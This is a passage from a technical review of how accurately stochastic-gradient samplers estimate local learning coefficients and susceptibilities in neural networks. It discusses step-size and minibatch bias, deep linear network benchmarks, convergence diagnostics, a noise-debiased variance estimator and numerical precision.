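Successive draws from a chain are correlated, so $N$ has to be the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. If the products of deviations have correlation $\rho$ between consecutive recorded draws, and this correlation decays geometrically with lag, the effective sample size is the number of recorded draws times $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho=0.78$, 400 recorded draws are equivalent to about 50 independent ones.

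By a rough calculation for the Gemma reward model of Wang and colleagues, the precision of the estimates depends heavily on the sampler's step size. In directions where the pull dominates, each step removes a fraction $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\gamma$ of the displacement. This fraction is 0.25 per cent at the nominal step size and 2.5 per cent at the largest step the preconditioner permits, assuming it also rescales the pull. Draws are recorded 30 steps apart, so successive displacements have a correlation of 0.93 at the nominal step size and 0.47 at the largest, and products of displacements have the square of that correlation. The 400 draws are therefore equivalent to about 30 independent draws at the nominal step size and about 250 at the largest, which gives standard errors of 0.18 and 0.06 for correlations near zero.

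Longer chains shrink this error, but they do nothing about the noise that minibatches add to the sampling itself. If single-example gradients have variance $s^2$ in some direction, a minibatch of $m$ examples adds variance $\epsilon^2(n\beta)^2s^2/4m$ to each step, on top of the deliberate noise of variance $\epsilon$. For small steps, the chain then settles into a distribution whose variance in that direction is too large by the factor

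$$1+\frac{\epsilon\,(n\beta)^2 s^2}{4m}$$

At the settings of Lau and colleagues' largest deep linear networks, the variance is about 5 per cent too large for $s^2=1$ and six times its correct value for $s^2=100$. In a well-fitted probabilistic model, the variance of the gradient in each direction roughly equals the curvature in that direction, since both approximate the Fisher information. Minibatch noise therefore spreads the draws most in the directions where the loss curves most, and it distorts some covariances more than others.

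Mensch and colleagues measured the distortion in a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 data points, whose exact posterior they could compute. They ran 2,000 parallel chains for 10,000 steps each, gradually reducing the step size, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the draws from the exact posterior. Perfect draws would give about 0.055. At a starting step size of $10^{-3}$, SGLD's divergence was 19.9 with minibatches of 8, 0.32 with minibatches of 128, and 0.058 with all the data. Cutting the starting step size to $10^{-4}$ reduced the divergence for minibatches of 8 to 0.48. They also tested a sampler that moves every weight up or down by a fixed amount at each step and uses the gradient only to set the probability of each direction, so an unusual minibatch can't move a weight far. At the larger step size and with minibatches of 8, its divergence was 6.1, about a third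 of SGLD's but still far from the exact posterior.

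## Tests on models whose true values are known

Mensch and colleagues could measure each sampler's error because the posterior for linear regression has a closed form. Singular models generally have no closed-form posterior, but mathematicians have worked out the learning coefficient for a few families of them. For those families, a researcher can compare the sampler's estimate with the true value.

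### Why exact values are rare

An exact calculation requires new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers times a factor that is never zero. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that such coordinates always exist, a result called resolution of singularities. Finding them for a particular loss is hard, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the problem intractable in general.

For the loss $u^2+v^4$, one substitution does most of the work.

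1. Write $u=sv^2$. The loss becomes $v^4(s^2+1)$. The factor $s^2+1$ never reaches zero, so only $v^4$ matters.
2. The substitution also changes areas, and $du\,dv$ becomes $v^2\,ds\,dv$.
3. The loss stays below $\varepsilon$ while $|v|$ is below roughly $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Integrating $v^2$ over that range gives an area proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, so the LLC is 3/4.

These steps cover the region where $u$ is at most a fixed multiple of $v^2$. A similar substitution covers the rest and gives the same exponent, which equals the sum of 1/2 for $u^2$ and 1/4 for $v^4$.

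In a neural network the weights multiply one another, and the calculation can need a long series of such substitutions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) lists Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and networks with one hidden layer among the models whose coefficient researchers had bounded or computed, but nobody had done so for a deep nonlinear network.

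### The exception: deep linear networks

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix computes, but its weights still have many flat directions, because different sets of layers have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. If there are $N$ layers, all of width $d$, and the target matrix has rank $r$ (the number of independent directions in its output), the formula simplifies to

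$$\lambda = \frac{r(2d-r)}{2} + \frac{(N+1)(d-r)^2 + a(N-a)}{4N}$$

where $a$ is the remainder when $d-r$ is divided by $N$. With one layer this gives $d^2/2$, the value for a regular model. For a target of zero, the coefficient falls to about $3d^2/8$ with two layers and approaches $d^2/4$ as the width and depth grow, even though every extra layer adds $d^2$ weights. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 and a target of rank 250 has ten million weights and a coefficient of about 373,000. Half the number of weights would be five million.

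Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among the perfect solutions. A second 2024 paper, by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, gives the LLC at each one. The perfect solutions form several smooth pieces that cross one another. A piece's codimension is the number of weights minus the number of directions in which one can move within the piece. The LLC at a solution is half the smallest codimension among the pieces that contain it.

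The smallest interesting case has two layers of width 2 and a target of zero. It has eight weights, and the perfect solutions are the pairs of weight matrices with $W_2W_1=0$.

| Piece | Free directions | Codimension | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1=0$, $W_2$ arbitrary | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| $W_2=0$, $W_1$ arbitrary | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both of rank 1, with $W_2$ cancelling the output of $W_1$ | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 | 3/2 |

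Where $W_1=0$ and $W_2$ is invertible, only the first piece is present and the LLC is 2. A direct check gives the same value, because near such a point the product is zero only if all four entries of $W_1$ are zero, and the loss rises quadratically in each of them. Where all eight weights are zero, the three pieces meet and the LLC is 3/2, which matches Aoyagi's formula, $(3\cdot4+0)/8$. The loss is a degree-four polynomial whose second derivatives are all zero at that point, so counting curved directions would give 0.

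### The first tests

Furman and Lau compared SGLD with an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA computes the gradient on the whole dataset, then accepts or rejects each proposed step with a probability that corrects for the finite step size. It samples the exact posterior if run for long enough.

The test network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty neurons and ten outputs, with ReLU activations. A random setting of its weights generated the labels, so that setting was an exact minimum of the loss. Across datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, SGLD with minibatches of 32 gave nearly the same estimates as MALA, and its computational advantage grew with the size of the dataset.

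The agreement between SGLD and MALA is good evidence that minibatches added little error in a network of fewer than a thousand weights. It is weaker evidence that either estimate was right, because the network's true LLC is unknown. Both samplers started at the same weights and used the same step size, $10^{-5}$. When steps are small, MALA accepts nearly every proposal and behaves like SGLD with a full gradient, so the two would also have agreed if both chains were too short.

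The true learning coefficients of deep linear networks are known, so estimates can be checked against them. Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million weights. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across this range, and they stayed close when the sampler started from weights found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training instead of the weights that generated the data. The four smallest classes have 99 or 100 runs each, the 10-million class has 93 and the largest has 54. Runs are missing partly because compute was limited and partly because some chains diverged, so the reported accuracy covers only the completed runs.

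The reference value was also a problem, because Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at random perfect solutions but compared it with Aoyagi's minimum over all perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound. They expected the two values to be close but said they did not know whether they were. In the two-by-two case, the bound is 3/2 at a point where the true value is 2, so an estimate 25 per cent too low would appear exact there. By the formula above, the true value in a network of equal widths is always less than twice the bound, and at many points the two are equal. The comparison could therefore show that the estimates had the right scale, but not that they were accurate to within a few per cent.

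Two of their other checks relied on known behaviour. Small deep linear networks trained from tiny weights learn their target one rank at a time, and the estimate rose with each increase in rank, although the chains ran for only 100 steps. In ReLU networks, multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it changes neither the predictions nor the LLC, and the estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, Furman and Lau used the known constant to set each layer's step size by hand, which largely undoes the rescaling before the sampler starts. They note that a practical sampler would have to learn those step sizes.

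### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the reference problem by constructing solutions whose LLC they could compute exactly. They used two kinds.

*Special* points are the most degenerate solutions, where the LLC equals Aoyagi's minimum. Each layer starts as a diagonal matrix with $r$ ones and zeros elsewhere, with $r$ chosen at random up to half the width. Random invertible matrices inserted between the layers then change the weights but not the LLC. These matrices stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most 1.65, which keeps the computation numerically stable.

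*Generic* points have a random rank in each layer and are less degenerate on average. Computing the LLC at such a point requires listing every piece of the solution set that passes through it. A computer finds these pieces by solving a series of integer optimisation problems, but the number of pieces grows so fast that this works only for small networks.

| Class | Layers | Width | Kind of point |
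|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2–5 | 5–50 | Special and generic |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | Special |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Special |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | Special |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Special |

The class names are approximate. A network in the 100M class can have from 0.5 million to 360 million weights, and one in the small class has at most 12,500. Each experiment used 100 random networks and one chain per network. Apart from the step size, the settings matched those Lau and colleagues used for their largest deep linear networks.

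They tested five samplers. Two were plain SGLD and the RMSProp version. A third, based on Adam, sets a step size for each weight as the RMSProp version does, but follows a running average of recent gradients. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights momentum and slows them with friction. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) adjusts that friction as it runs.

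For each sampler and step size, Hitchcock and Hoogland recorded the relative error $(\hat\lambda-\lambda)/\lambda$, the share of runs that failed numerically, and the order-preservation rate, which is the proportion of pairs of networks whose estimates are in the right order. Random guessing would give a rate of one half. They plot all three measures against step size but don't tabulate them, so the results are easier to state as comparisons than as percentages.

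Every sampler had some step size at which its average error at special points was about zero. For plain SGLD in the large classes, a substantial share of runs failed at those step sizes. The average over the remaining runs is hard to trust because the networks on which a sampler fails are unlikely to be a random sample. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clear at 1 and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and hard to see at 100,000.

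In the small class, the results depended on the kind of point.

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, widely scattered | Close to the truth |
| RMSProp version | Close, at most slightly high | Systematically too high |
| Adam version | Close, at most slightly high | Systematically too high |
| SGHMC | Close, more scattered | Close |
| SGNHT | Close, more scattered | Close |

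SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall here, but the RMSProp and Adam versions of SGLD did better at special points in the largest networks. Nobody knows whether the overestimate at generic points persists at that scale, because the exact values there are unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimate. Raising SGLD's step size did not fix its underestimate at special points and caused more runs to fail.

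A bias that depends on the kind of solution can distort comparisons between checkpoints, the most common use of the LLC. Suppose a network moves during training from a special point with a true LLC of 100 to a generic point with a true LLC of 110. If SGLD underestimates the first by 15 per cent and is correct at the second, the estimate rises from 85 to 110. If the RMSProp version is correct at the first and overestimates the second by 10 per cent, the estimate rises from 100 to 121. The percentages are invented, but the directions of the errors match the benchmark. Both samplers more than double the true rise of 10, so comparing their results would not reveal the error.

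In the larger classes, the RMSProp and Adam versions kept the true order over a wider range of step sizes than the others did, including step sizes too small for accurate values. But the ordering task was easy. By the formula above, the LLC of a special point in the 100M class lies between about $0.26d^2$ and $0.47d^2$, while $d^2$ varies by a factor of 36. In nearly two thirds of random pairs, the wider network has the larger LLC regardless of depth and rank, and a sampler with a steady bias of 30 per cent would rank these pairs correctly. Two checkpoints of one network have the same width, and their LLCs may differ by only a few per cent. The benchmark's order-preservation rate does not measure performance on pairs like that.

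The other difficulty is choosing the step size. In the comparison of special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size that turned out to be most accurate, which requires knowing the true LLC. In a language model, a researcher has to rely on signs that the step size is too large. With the RMSProp version, beyond a certain step size the loss shows large spikes and the estimates jump to many times $d/2$ (where $d$ is the total number of weights), which is impossible for a true LLC. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, and its loss curve looks normal throughout. The two versions are about equally accurate, but these warning signs are a good practical reason to prefer RMSProp.

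### How much this carries over to language models

The benchmark confirms that a sampler can recover a very degenerate geometry in 100 million dimensions, which the convergence proofs do not guarantee. But the conditions are favourable, because the network can represent the target exactly and the chain starts at an exact minimum, and neither holds for a language model.

The benchmark's curvatures are favourable to the sampler too. Inputs lie between −10 and 10 and the scrambling matrices are mild, so the published recipe implies that, at a special point, every direction with a nonzero second derivative has one of at least about 9. In all other directions, the loss is flatter than any parabola. Under the quadratic formula, the Gaussian pull matters only for curvatures near $\gamma/n\beta$, which is about 0.000014 here, so it barely affects the curved directions. In a trained language model,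 the curvatures are probably spread across a continuous range. The pull is also much stronger relative to the loss at Chen and Murfet's Pythia-6.9B settings, where $\gamma/n\beta$ is 30 and a direction of curvature 9 would add 0.12 to the estimate instead of 0.5. Success on the benchmark supports the sampler at the benchmark's settings, but it is little evidence about estimates made with a relative pull two million times stronger.

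Deep linear networks also have only one kind of degeneracy. At their perfect solutions, the LLC is always half the local codimension, which for models in general is only an upper bound. For example, the loss $u^4$ has a single solution, $u=0$, with codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Nonlinear networks may have many perfect solutions whose LLC is below the bound. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge this limitation and call for a wider set of benchmarks. They also ran two of the samplers on a small transformer, where there is no true value to compare against.

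### Exact checks of covariances

A correct LLC does not imply correct susceptibilities or influence scores, because the LLC depends only on the average loss. Suppose a model has two directions of equal curvature and no Gaussian pull, and the sampler's variance is 50 per cent too large in the first direction and 50 per cent too small in the second. The errors cancel in the average loss, so the estimated LLC is exactly 1, the true value. But the estimated covariance of two training examples' losses is about 50 per cent too large if both depend mainly on the first direction, and about 50 per cent too small if both depend on the second.

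Sampling error can give an influence estimate the wrong sign. Let a single weight $u$ have a Gaussian posterior centred at 0 with variance $s^2$, and let two examples have losses $(u-p)^2/2$ and $(u-q)^2/2$. Their exact covariance is $pq\,s^2+s^4/2$, which is −0.001 when $p=0.3$, $q=-0.2$ and $s^2=0.1$. A sampler whose draws have a variance 50 per cent too large gives +0.002. The same error makes the LLC estimate 50 per cent too high, but it makes the influence score suggest that one example helps with the other when it slightly hurts.

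Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, tested sampled susceptibilities against properties they could prove. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads one symbol at a time and follows a table of rules. They replaced each rule's next step with a probability distribution, so that a machine becomes a point in a continuous space and nearby points are machines that sometimes make mistakes. The task was to decide whether a string contains an A or a 0. The susceptibility matrix had 28 rows, one for each input string, and 15 columns, one for each table entry.

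By one theorem, if a machine treats A like 0 and B like 1, swapping A with 0 and B with 1 must leave its susceptibility matrix unchanged. Snikkers and colleagues measured the share of the matrix's squared size that violates this symmetry. For a machine with the symmetry, perfect estimates would give a share of exactly zero. Across five example machines and two versions of the swap, the share was 0.005 to 0.040 where the symmetry holds and 0.19 to 0.30 where it does not. Over the 38,019 distinct solutions they found, the medians were about 0.015 with the symmetry and 0.19 without it.

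The sampler therefore separates the two cases clearly, but the noise is not small. A share of 0.040 means that the violating part is a fifth as large as the whole matrix. If sampling error were spread evenly over the matrix, only half of its squared size would fall in that part, so the total error would be about 10 to 28 per cent of the matrix's size in the five machines. The model had 60 free parameters and only 28 inputs, so its gradients were computed exactly, and the test does not cover SGLD's minibatch noise. The sampler was also a variant of Langevin dynamics designed for probabilities. The test does not detect errors that respect the symmetry, so a chain that ran at the wrong temperature, or spread too widely in every direction, could still pass.

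By the second theorem, two blocks of the matrix have rank at most 2 if accepted and rejected strings pass through separate sets of intermediate states. The estimated blocks met this bound to floating-point precision, while comparable blocks in another machine had ranks of 4 and 5. Random error would normally raise the rank of an estimated matrix, but here the relevant losses are exactly zero at every draw used for those blocks, so each column of the estimate is a mixture of the same two vectors, whatever weights the chain visited. The result confirms the theorem and the code, but it doesn't show that the chain sampled well, because a chain that had barely moved from its starting point would also have met the bound.

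## How much the estimates move with sampler settings, noise and random seed

A language model's true LLC and covariances are unknown, so the available evidence on reliability comes from repeating an estimate with a different sampler setting, minibatch or random seed and comparing the results.

### How researchers choose the settings

Researchers usually try several step sizes and plot the loss along each chain. They look for settings where the loss rises from its value at the trained weights and levels off without sudden spikes, and where the chains' averages agree. They then use those settings for every checkpoint so that the estimates are comparable. Baker and colleagues, for example, used one group of settings to sample 29 checkpoints of a transformer with three million parameters, from its random initial weights to training step 49,900.

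Those settings follow a 2024 study by George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, which estimated a "refined" LLC for each attention head by letting only that head's weights vary. Baker and colleagues used a slightly stronger pull.

| Study | Step size | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/n\beta$ | Chains × draws | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined LLCs of attention heads | 0.001 | 30 | 200 | 6.7 | 4 × 200 | Plain SGLD |
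| Susceptibilities to whole datasets, 3M-parameter model | 0.001 | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 × 200 | Plain SGLD |
| Susceptibilities to single tokens, same model | 0.001 | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 × 100 | Plain SGLD |
| Susceptibilities, Gemma 2 9B reward model | $10^{-7}$ | 300 | 50,000 | 167 | 4 × 100 | RMSProp version |

In the quadratic formula, $\gamma/n\beta$ is the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full value. This curvature differs by a factor of 25 between the refined-LLC study and the Gemma study, so the two sets of chains measure the landscape at different scales.

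A strong pull also makes it easy to pass the usual check that the loss has levelled off. With a step size of 0.001 and $\gamma=300$, the pull removes 15 per cent of the displacement in a flat direction at every step. Within 20 steps, the chain's starting position has almost no effect on where it is, and its loss soon levels off. This happens because the pull stops the chain from going further, so a flat loss curve is little evidence that the chain has explored the valley around the trained weights.

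### Why a stable chain can still be wrong

The step size causes an error that the usual checks don't detect. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, each step removes a fraction $k=\frac{\epsilon}{2}(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$ of the displacement.

1. One step turns the displacement $u$ into $(1-k)u$ plus noise of variance $\epsilon$.
2. Once the chain has settled, its variance $v$ no longer changes, so $v=(1-k)^2v+\epsilon$.
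3. Solving for $v$ gives the correct variance, $1/(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$, multiplied by $\frac{1}{1-k/2}$.

The direction's contribution to the LLC estimate grows by the same factor. If $k$ exceeds 2, the chain diverges. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the equivalent result for the loss $u^2$ and checks it by simulation. At the smaller of two step sizes, the formula predicted an estimate of 0.526 and the chains gave 0.528.

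The error can be large at the settings of the 3M-parameter study.

| Curvature | Contribution with exact sampling | Contribution with a step size of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 2.60 |
| 120 | 0.46 | 18.5 |
| above 123 | below 0.5 | diverges |

Each direction of a quadratic loss should contribute at most 0.5 to the estimated learning coefficient. In a direction of curvature 100, a chain jumps back and forth across the minimum and gives an inflated value, yet it appears to have converged because its loss levels off at once and every chain settles at the same value. It is unknown how many directions of a language model are that steep, but curvature reached about 150 in the small image network that Chen and Murfet cite.

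The error also varies during training. If a direction's curvature rises from 10 to 50 between two checkpoints, its exact contribution rises by 0.17 and its sampled contribution by 0.46, so the errors don't cancel even when both checkpoints use the same step size.

A step size that is too large can bring an estimate closer to the theoretical value. Cai sampled the loss $u^2v^2$, whose LLC is 1/2, at settings where a perfect sampler would give 0.43. The best-behaved step size gave 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over five trials. A step size ten times larger, which Cai classes as severely unstable, gave 0.52. The instability did show in an estimator based on the variance of the loss, which rose from 0.43 to 3.1 and varied widely between trials.

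An estimate that barely changes with a setting can also mislead. In the same model, Cai varied the width $h$ of the Gaussian pull, which is $1/\sqrt\gamma$ in the notation used here. The estimate stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 for every width from 1 to 50. Cai's formula for a pull centred on the minimum gives an exact value that rises from about 0.41 to 0.46 over that range. The estimates for widths of 20 and 50 were identical to four decimal places, which suggests that the chains never went far enough for the pull to matter.

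### Convergence diagnostics

Statisticians use two standard numbers to judge whether chains have run for long enough. R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992, compares the spread between chains with the spread inside them:

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{B}{W}}$$

$N$ is the number of draws per chain, $B$ is the variance of the chain averages, and $W$ is the average variance within a chain. If all chains sample the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1. The current standard is a value below about 1.01.

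$\hat R$ works best when the chains start far apart, because they then agree only if they no longer depend on their starting points. Chains for LLCs and susceptibilities all start at the trained weights, so they can agree before they have converged. Suppose that in each of four chains the loss rises steadily by 1 over 200 recorded draws, with random noise of 0.1. The chains' averages agree almost perfectly, so $\hat R$ is 0.997. The usual remedy is to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. In this example, that raises $\hat R$ to about 1.8, which shows that the loss is still rising.

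Researchers also have to choose which quantity to compute R-hat for. A good R-hat for the total loss indicates that the average loss, which the LLC estimate depends on, has settled, but a covariance between two tokens may settle much later. No version of R-hat detects the step-size error above, because all the chains converge to the same wrong distribution.

The effective sample size is the other standard diagnostic. Cai points out that estimating a variance requires accurate averages of both the loss and its square, and that whichever decorrelates more slowly sets the effective number of draws. Estimating a covariance likewise requires an accurate average of the product of two losses. If the chains in the single-token estimates of Baker and colleagues recorded every step, the pull would leave a correlation of 0.85 between successive displacements in flat directions and 0.72 between successive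 products of displacements. The 400 draws would then be equivalent to about 64 independent ones, and a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.12.

Effective sample size describes only the region the chain visited. If a chain never leaves one small part of the valley, its draws can be nearly independent and still miss most of the posterior.

### Two samplers on a four-layer transformer

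Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether their results on deep linear networks carry over to a language model. They trained a four-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. They estimated the LLC of individual heads at checkpoints throughout training, using plain SGLD and the RMSProp version at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003.

The RMSProp version of SGLD gave similar curves over training across a wider range of step sizes, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. It failed visibly when the step size was too large, returning "not a number". Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that it can return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of error.

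The comparison could test the samplers only for consistency. If plain SGLD gives different curves at different step sizes, at most one can be right, which is good evidence against plain SGLD. Consistent curves from the RMSProp version are weaker evidence in its favour. The published curves also cover only one of the 32 heads, the second in the third layer.

The two samplers were not really compared at equal step sizes either, because RMSProp's rescaling can make a nominal step of 0.001 much longer or shorter than it is in plain SGLD. The four values therefore cover different parts of each sampler's usable range. This matters less for the practical advice, since a researcher can tune only the nominal value and benefits when more values work.

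Preconditioning may add its own bias. When a sampler's step size depends on its position, it needs an extra drift correction to sample the right distribution, and the version Hitchcock and Hoogland ran doesn't have one. Without that correction, a chain spends too much time where its steps are short. Under RMSProp, those are places with large gradients, where the loss is usually higher, so the average loss and the LLC come out too high. The bias shrinks as the running average of the gradients covers more steps. The unexplained overestimates at generic points in the deep linear benchmark are in the same direction, but nobody has shown that this bias causes them. The curves for different step sizes could agree even if all of them had this kind of bias.

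### Noise from measuring the loss on minibatches

Minibatches add noise to both the sampler's gradients and the recorded losses. The standard LLC estimator averages many losses, which cancels most of the loss noise except in the baseline. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute the baseline, the loss at the starting weights, from a single minibatch, so further sampling doesn't reduce its error. At $n\beta=30$, with 64 texts per minibatch whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, the baseline alone gives the estimate a standard error of 1.5. Chains that start with the same minibatch share this error, so they can agree on a wrong estimate.

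The baseline is a bigger problem when a checkpoint isn't at a minimum, and most language-model checkpoints probably aren't. In 2019 Toru Imai proposed an estimator that doesn't need a baseline. It follows from the relation between temperature and average loss, where $t$ again stands for $n\beta$.

1. The average excess loss under the posterior is $\lambda/t$.
2. The variance of the loss equals minus the derivative of that average with respect to $t$, which is $\lambda/t^2$.
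3. Multiplying the variance by $t^2$ leaves $\lambda$.

Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the variance-based estimator isn't affected by how far the loss at the trained weights is above the local minimum. It still depends on the sampler settings. For a quadratic loss with its minimum at the trained weights, a direction of curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ contributes 1/8 to this estimator, compared with 1/4 to the standard estimator and 1/2 to the true LLC.

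Noise in the recorded losses adds to their variance instead of averaging out, so it inflates an LLC estimate based on that variance. In Cai's test on the loss $u^2$, the noise in a single loss measurement had a standard deviation of only 0.002, and each recorded loss averaged 64 measurements. But the estimate multiplies the variance by $t^2$, and with $t$ at 10,000 the noise added 6.25. The raw estimate was 6.83, while the true LLC is 0.5.

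Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), measures the noise directly by computing the loss on $N$ separate minibatches at each recorded weight setting. Because the weights are fixed, any variance among the $N$ values is noise. SIVE averages this variance over the weight settings, divides it by $N$, and subtracts the result from the variance in loss between settings. In the test this reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58, close to the 0.55 that a chain with that step size would give if the loss were measured without noise.

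Cai proves that the correction gives an unbiased estimate of the loss variance along the path the chain took. The proof requires fresh minibatches that aren't used to update the chain, but it doesn't require the chain to have converged. The correction therefore removes only measurement noise, and all the sampling errors discussed above remain.

Cai then trained five small networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and ran five chains at each checkpoint.

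| Estimate, averaged over the five networks | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Share of raw variance due to noise | 55.1% | 77.5% | 59.2% |
| SIVE | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| Standard estimator, baseline at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Standard estimator, baseline at the lowest recorded loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |

These estimates come from the same chains but follow different trends during training. The standard estimator rises throughout, while the raw variance and the version of the estimator that uses the lowest recorded loss as its baseline both fall throughout. SIVE falls and then rises. A researcher who saw only one of these curves could conclude that the network's complexity grew, shrank, or shrank and then grew late in training.

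The results varied little across random seeds. In all five networks, the share due to noise at epoch 40 was between 77.0 and 78.1 per cent, and SIVE rose after that epoch. Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four widths of the Gaussian pull, and the fall and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. The exception was at the widest setting, where the average rise was smaller than its standard deviation.

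The values themselves depended heavily on the width. At epoch 40, the SIVE estimate was 64.5 at the narrowest setting and 840 at the widest, while the share due to noise fell from 88.2 to 62.5 per cent. The 77.5 per cent figure comes from one checkpoint of one small network at one setting, so it can't be carried over to other experiments.

The late rise may not come from the shape of the valley either. On a uniform slope with no curvature, the variance estimator is still positive, at $t^2h^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient at the checkpoint. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss that such a slope explains, the late rise disappeared on average at every width. Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic tied to a particular width and does not claim that it estimates the LLC in these networks.

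This single-author preprint tests one network design on one simple dataset, MNIST, where the correction saved little work. Each recorded loss used 512 minibatches of 64 examples, or 32,768 evaluations. Evaluating all 60,000 training examples would have taken less than twice as many and removed the noise completely. Evaluating a language model's whole training set isn't feasible, so repeated evaluation would be more useful for language models.

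Susceptibilities are less affected by this problem, because the loss on a fixed token involves no minibatch. Noise still enters through the overall loss $L$, which appears on both sides of the covariance $-\mathrm{Cov}(L,\,\ell_i-L)$. If both copies of $L$ are computed on the same minibatch, the noise adds its variance to the result. This amount is the same for every token, so Baker and colleagues remove it when they subtract the average over tokens before analysing the matrix.

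### Sweeps and seeds for susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues say sampling quality is the main limitation of their method and that the effect of SGLD settings on susceptibility estimates "remains poorly understood". Their appendices cover additional training runs and the sampling variance of their main components, but include no sweep of the sampler's settings. Later studies by Hitchcock and Hoogland and by Cai vary these settings for estimates of the average or variance of the loss, but neither shows how a matrix of covariances changes.

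The additional training runs provide evidence of repeatability. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for every head and a large sample of tokens, then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in the resulting matrix. In the second component, the heads with positive values were those of the induction circuit, the group of heads that lets the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. An earlier study had identified this circuit by other means. The same split appeared in all four models they trained from different random seeds.

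The second component explained only 1.83 per cent of the variance in the model's first layer and 0.39 per cent in its second. In a single model, a pattern this small could easily be sampling error, but sampling error would be unlikely to single out the induction circuit four times. The result supports using susceptibilities to find groups of related heads, though it doesn't show that individual entries in the matrix are accurate.

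The first component was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95.34 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.14 per cent in the second. Baker and colleagues interpret it as the model's knowledge of where words begin and end. Part of it might instead come from the way they compute the estimate, which combines two sets of chains. In one set only the head's weights vary, and in the other all weights vary. Writing $\langle\cdot\rangle_C$ for averages over the head-only chains and $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\text{all}}$ for averages over the full chains, their estimate equals

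$$-\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi,\,\ell_i-L) \;+\; \langle\phi\rangle_C\bigl(\langle\ell_i-L\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle\ell_i-L\rangle_C\bigr)$$

The second term is a product, not a covariance. It multiplies the head's average excess loss by how much more the token's loss rises, relative to the overall loss, when all weights move than when only the head's do. If moving a single head barely changes the token's loss, this difference is almost the same for every head, and the term adds a pattern that all heads share. Its size depends on how far the full chains move, and therefore on $\gamma$ and $n\beta$. Computing the two terms separately at several settings would show how much of the first component the second term explains.

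### Numerical precision

Computers store each weight with limited precision, so a change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring storable values is lost to rounding. Large language models often run in 16-bit formats, where these gaps are wide.

| Format | Gap near a weight of 0.05 | Gap near a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.00024 | 0.0039 |
| float16 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| float32 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000006 |

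Each SGLD step adds noise with standard deviation $\sqrt\epsilon$. At the step size of the 3M-parameter study this is 0.03, which is large enough to change weights stored in any of these formats. At the nominal step size of the Gemma study it is 0.0003. In bfloat16, that noise would move a weight of 0.05 at about 70 per cent of steps, but it would practically never move a weight of 0.5, because that would take noise of more than six standard deviations. The sampler would leave the largest weights frozen at their trained values without any error message, and the estimate would describe only the smaller weights. Preconditioning can raise the noise to 0.001 for weights with tiny gradients, but this is only about half the size needed to move a weight of 0.5.

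The standard remedy is to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, apply every update to that copy, and round only when running the model. Small steps then accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded weights. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Hitchcock and Hoogland list numerical precision among their sampler settings. Precision probably made no difference in their small transformers, where the steps were long, but anyone replicating the work on a larger model would need to know it.

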